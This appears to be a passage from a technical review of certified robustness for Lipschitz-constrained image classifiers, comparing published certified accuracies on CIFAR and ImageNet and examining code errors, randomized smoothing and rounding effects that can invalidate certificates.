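Falling test accuracy doesn't prove overfitting without a better fit to the training set. A larger network might instead have used its capacity to get more difficult images right, at the expense of large margins. The results with Hu and colleagues' generated images make overfitting more plausible:

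| Dataset | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | Yes | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
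| CIFAR-100 | 512 | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the 256-million-parameter network gained only 3.2 points in clean accuracy but 11.6 points in certified accuracy at 108/255, where it had certified fewer images than the 64-million-parameter version. With generated images, doubling the network again raised accuracy at every radius on both datasets. The largest network certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 78.3% for BRONet, which also used generated images.

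Data mattered more than size in these experiments. Adding generated images to the training data raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 6.0 points. With those images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt scored only 0.9 points higher than a BRONet with about a quarter as many parameters.

The last doubling mostly helped at small radii. On CIFAR-10, it added 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, but less than one point at each of the two larger radii. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose by 4.0 points at 36/255 and 0.7 at 72/255. So the larger network classified more images correctly without giving many more of them a large margin. Training it with a larger target radius or offset would show whether the loss directed the extra capacity to small margins or the network could not achieve larger ones.

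## What the reported certified accuracies can and cannot show

In 2021 a GloRo network certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255, and in 2026 the largest LipNeXt certified 81.7%. Networks grew from 8 million to 512 million parameters over those years, but researchers also changed the layers, the losses and the training data. The table follows the main steps, with figures mostly as *LipNeXt* collects them:

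| Year | Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Loss | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GloRo | 8 | No | TRADES version | 58.4 | – |
| 2022 | AOL | 136 | No | Cross-entropy with offset | 64.0 | Several: layers, loss, size |
| 2023 | SLL, corrected | 236 | No | Cross-entropy with offset | 64.8 | Several: layers, size, training |
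| 2023 | LiResNet | 49 | No | EMMA | 66.9 | Several: layers, loss, size |
| 2023 | LiResNet with dense layers | 83 | No | EMMA | 69.8 | Several: dense layers, neck, training radius |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 | No | Logit annealing | 70.6 | Several: convolutions, loss, size |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64 | No | EMMA | 71.2 | Several: layers, optimiser, loss |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 | No | EMMA | 73.2 | Size |
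| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 | Yes | EMMA | 79.2 | Data |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 512 | Yes | EMMA | 81.7 | Size |

Only the last three steps changed one thing at a time, and they account for 10.5 of the 23.3 points, with 4.5 from size and 6.0 from generated images. The other 12.8 points come from steps that combined several changes.

More parameters can't explain all of those 12.8 points. The small LiResNet reached 64.4% with 5 million parameters, six points more than the GloRo network reached with 8 million. Its blocks were easier to train, so it may still have had more capacity in the sense of fitting its objective better, but its loss was different too. Experiments within a single paper are more informative. Linear residual blocks added 7.1 points to a 12-block network, and eight dense layers added 3.4 to a later one. One can't add these gains together, because each depends on the rest of the pipeline.

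Small differences between rows are weak evidence that one network is better than another. Hu et al. and Lai et al. both trained the LiResNet with dense layers on real images alone, and their results differed by 0.6 points, the same as the smaller LipNeXt's lead over BRONet.

### Rankings that depend on the radius

AOL certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, more than either LipNeXt trained on real images alone, although its clean accuracy was about ten points below the smaller LipNeXt's. AOL starts to certify more images than the smaller LipNeXt at a radius of about 89/255, estimated by interpolating between the published radii.

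One can combine the accuracies at different radii into a single number by averaging the certified radius over all test images, counting errors as zero and capping radii at 108/255. By this measure, the smaller LipNeXt scores about 0.27 and AOL about 0.26, a much smaller gap than LipNeXt's 7.2-point lead at 36/255 suggests.

Changing the loss can move a network along this trade-off without changing its architecture. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) trained their largest SLL network with three offsets in the loss, which correspond to target radii of 1, 1.5 and 2. Raising the offset from the smallest to the largest lowered clean accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 65.7% to 64.6%, but raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 16.3% to 29.6%. These figures come from code that contains an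 error, but the same code produced all of them, so the pattern probably holds.

### Two sets of figures for the same SLL network

Hu and colleagues list SLL X-Large, the version with 236 million parameters, with certified accuracies of 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% at the three standard radii on CIFAR-10. *LipNeXt* lists it at 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1%. Both papers copied their figures correctly from Araujo and colleagues, who report the higher ones in their main results and the lower ones in an erratum added as an appendix.

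| Network | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) | Radius 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL X-Large, original | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| SLL X-Large, corrected | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |

The error was in a safeguard against division by zero. An SLL layer divides each unit's step by a sum of absolute values. In the full version, the layer also learns a positive number qᵢ for each unit and weights the terms of that sum by qⱼ/qᵢ. The original code divided by qᵢ + 10⁻⁶ instead of qᵢ. This makes the sum too small and the step too long, so the layer is no longer 1-Lipschitz. The effect is negligible when qᵢ is near 1, but the step doubles when qᵢ falls to 10⁻⁶.

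Araujo and colleagues tried two repairs. The first replaces each qᵢ with its exponential, which can't reach zero, and gives the corrected figures above. The second trains with the old formula and certifies with the exact one, and its results were within a percentage point of the first's.

The correction lowers certified accuracy by 1.0 point at a radius of 36/255 and by 6.7 points at a radius of 1, as one would expect if the original radii were too large by a constant factor. Matching the two curves suggests a factor of roughly 1.17. The network has 135 layers, so an average error of 0.12% per layer would compound to that factor.

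Araujo and colleagues reported that SLL outperformed AOL at every radius, but in the corrected figures it does so only at 36/255. Its lead over CPL at that radius shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.4. Longer training could explain the remaining lead, because Araujo and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs, while Meunier and colleagues trained CPL for 200. The erratum's table covers only the two CIFAR datasets, and *LipNeXt* still lists the original SLL figures for Tiny-ImageNet.

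### Losses in the proof and in the classifier

Certificates and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, together divide a network's test images into four groups. For Hu and colleagues' LiResNet with CHORD layers and generated images, the shares on CIFAR-10 are as follows:

| Outcome | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any perturbation | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
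| Correct, but AutoAttack changed the prediction | 4.7 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| Withstood AutoAttack, but has no certificate | 4.2 | 9.8 | 16.1 |
| Certified | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |

At a radius of 36/255, a perfect proof could add at most 4.2 points to this network's certified accuracy, while the classifier fails on at least 17.7% of the images. At 108/255, a perfect proof could add up to 16.1 points, and the classifier fails on at least 30.4% of the images. On CIFAR-100 at 36/255, the figures are 5.4 points and 44.5%, so the classifier's errors matter even more on a harder dataset.

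The proof looks weaker when we compare distances. The network kept 69.6% accuracy under attack at a radius of 108/255, but its certified accuracy was that high only up to about 63/255. The other two radii give similar ratios, so a typical certified radius is a little over half the distance at which AutoAttack succeeds. Some of this gap may be due to AutoAttack missing closer adversarial examples.

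A loose bound may also have caused some of the errors in the first two rows, by restricting the network during training.

Comparisons between papers can easily mix up different networks. Hu and colleagues' table of attack results includes an SLL Large network with 54.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the SLL Large network that Araujo and colleagues certified had 46.4%.

Certificates can also be invalid even when the certified accuracy is below the accuracy under attack. The original SLL X-Large network had 70.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 36/255, above its reported certified accuracy of 65.8%, so this test did not reveal the error in the code.

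### Randomized smoothing at the same radii

Randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote of a base network over copies of an image with added Gaussian noise. A more one-sided vote gives a larger certified radius.

The certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p is unknown, a lower limit has to be estimated from the votes. If all 2,000 noisy copies get the same class, p is at least 0.9965, with a 0.1% chance of error, which certifies a radius of 2.7σ. If all 100,000 agree in a larger sample, the certified radius rises to 3.8σ.

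Leino and colleagues point out that an error rate of 0.1% makes some false certificates likely in a test set of thousands of images. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, that rate allows about ten false certificates. Lowering it requires either more noisy copies of each image or smaller certified radii.

Hu and colleagues compared their network with smoothing results published up to 2022 on CIFAR-10. The middle row takes the best smoothing result at each radius:

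| Method | 0.25 (%) | 0.5 (%) | 0.75 (%) | 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First randomized smoothing result (2019) | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Best smoothing result | 79.3 | 65.5 | 51.9 | 39.8 |
| LiResNet with CHORD layers | 69.5 | 52.2 | 41.7 | 35.1 |

The Lipschitz network did better than the first smoothing method at every radius but was 5 to 13 points behind the best smoothing method. Its clean accuracy fell from 87.0% in the first column to 68.1% in the last, so the row combines results from more than one network.

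LipNeXt has narrowed this gap but not closed it. At a radius of 0.25, interpolation gives a certified accuracy of about 72% for the largest version, seven points below the 2022 smoothing result. (The same interpolation gives 69.2% for the LiResNet, close to its measured 69.5%.) At a radius of 0.5, that LipNeXt's certified accuracy must be lower than the 55.8% it reached at 108/255 (0.424). On ImageNet, the smoothing result of Zargarbashi and colleagues at a radius of about 36/255 was roughly 15 points higher than that of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt.

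Smoothing also provides evidence about why Lipschitz networks underfit. Brau and colleagues explain that applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed classifier's class probabilities gives scores that are each 1/σ-Lipschitz, whatever the base network. Because the noise enforces the bound, the base network needs no orthogonal layers or norm limits. The results therefore suggest that functions with a suitable Lipschitz bound can certify more test images than current Lipschitz networks do. If so, the shortfall comes from the networks' architectures, training or data rather than from the bound.

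### When a certificate is wrong

Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if every image it certifies is robust at the stated radius. Stopping power iteration too early breaks this condition because it underestimates the Lipschitz constant. If the estimates for 20 layers were each 1% too low, the certified radius would be 22% too large.

Waiting until the estimate stops changing isn't completely safe either. If W = diag(1, 0.9) and the starting vector is close to (0.001, 1), the first estimate is 0.90000 and after ten rounds it is still only 0.90001, although the true norm is 1. A program could easily stop there. Such a start is improbable, but power iteration alone can't rule it out.

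Gram iteration avoids this problem by starting with the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, so that the largest singular value dominates, and takes the matching root. For the same W, the successive bounds are 1.35, 1.13, 1.05 and 1.01. Stopping early makes the certificate smaller, but it is still valid.

Programming errors can do far more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two bugs and a rounding problem in the public GloRo code. One bug could make the computed Lipschitz constant much too small, and the other could cause the program to certify some outputs that were not robust. In one MNIST demonstration, the program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58 for a network with no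 robust training. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

This doesn't mean published GloRo results are wrong by a similar amount, because the demonstration used a network that Tobler and colleagues had deliberately altered to trigger the bug. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network. The danger is greater for someone who downloads a network from an untrusted source and relies on the program to check it.

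Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier first computes upper bounds on how fast the difference between each pair of scores can change. For each output, it then checks that the highest score exceeds every other score by more than the radius times the bound for that pair. The certifier avoids rounding by calculating with exact fractions, though Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. It handles only dense ReLU networks, so it can't certify LiResNet, BRONet or LipNeXt.

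### Rounding and low precision

As Murray showed, rounding can invalidate a certificate. One reason is that it changes the weights. The matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) is orthogonal, but the 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits and stores 0.6 and 0.8 as about 0.6016 and 0.8008. The stored matrix makes every vector 0.16% longer. A 32-block LipNeXt has 64 orthogonal matrices, and if each had this error, the network's Lipschitz constant could exceed 1 by about 10%. The actual excess could be lower because rounding also makes some entries smaller. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller.

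Rounding also affects the scores. Suppose it can shift any computed score by up to η. A margin involves two scores, and both can be wrong at the original image and again at the perturbed one, so the certified radius falls to

(margin − 4η) / (√2·L).

With a margin of 0.5, L = 1 and η = 0.01, the radius falls from 0.354 to 0.325. An η of this size is realistic in bfloat16, since storing a score between 2 and 4 can by itself shift it by 0.008.

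*LipNeXt* describes training in bfloat16 but gives no bound on rounding error. Brau and colleagues note that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If the true constant were 10% higher than claimed, the largest network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would fall by about 1.3 points at 36/255 and by nearly 4 at 108/255. These drops are small compared with the progress since 2021, but larger than many of the differences between recent architectures.

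Training in low precision doesn't have to weaken the final certificate. After training, one can make the matrices orthogonal again in higher precision, compute upper bounds on the norms of the stored weights, and subtract an allowance for rounding from every margin. The certificate holds only for the arithmetic used in that calculation, so a copy of the network run in 16-bit arithmetic needs its own error bound.
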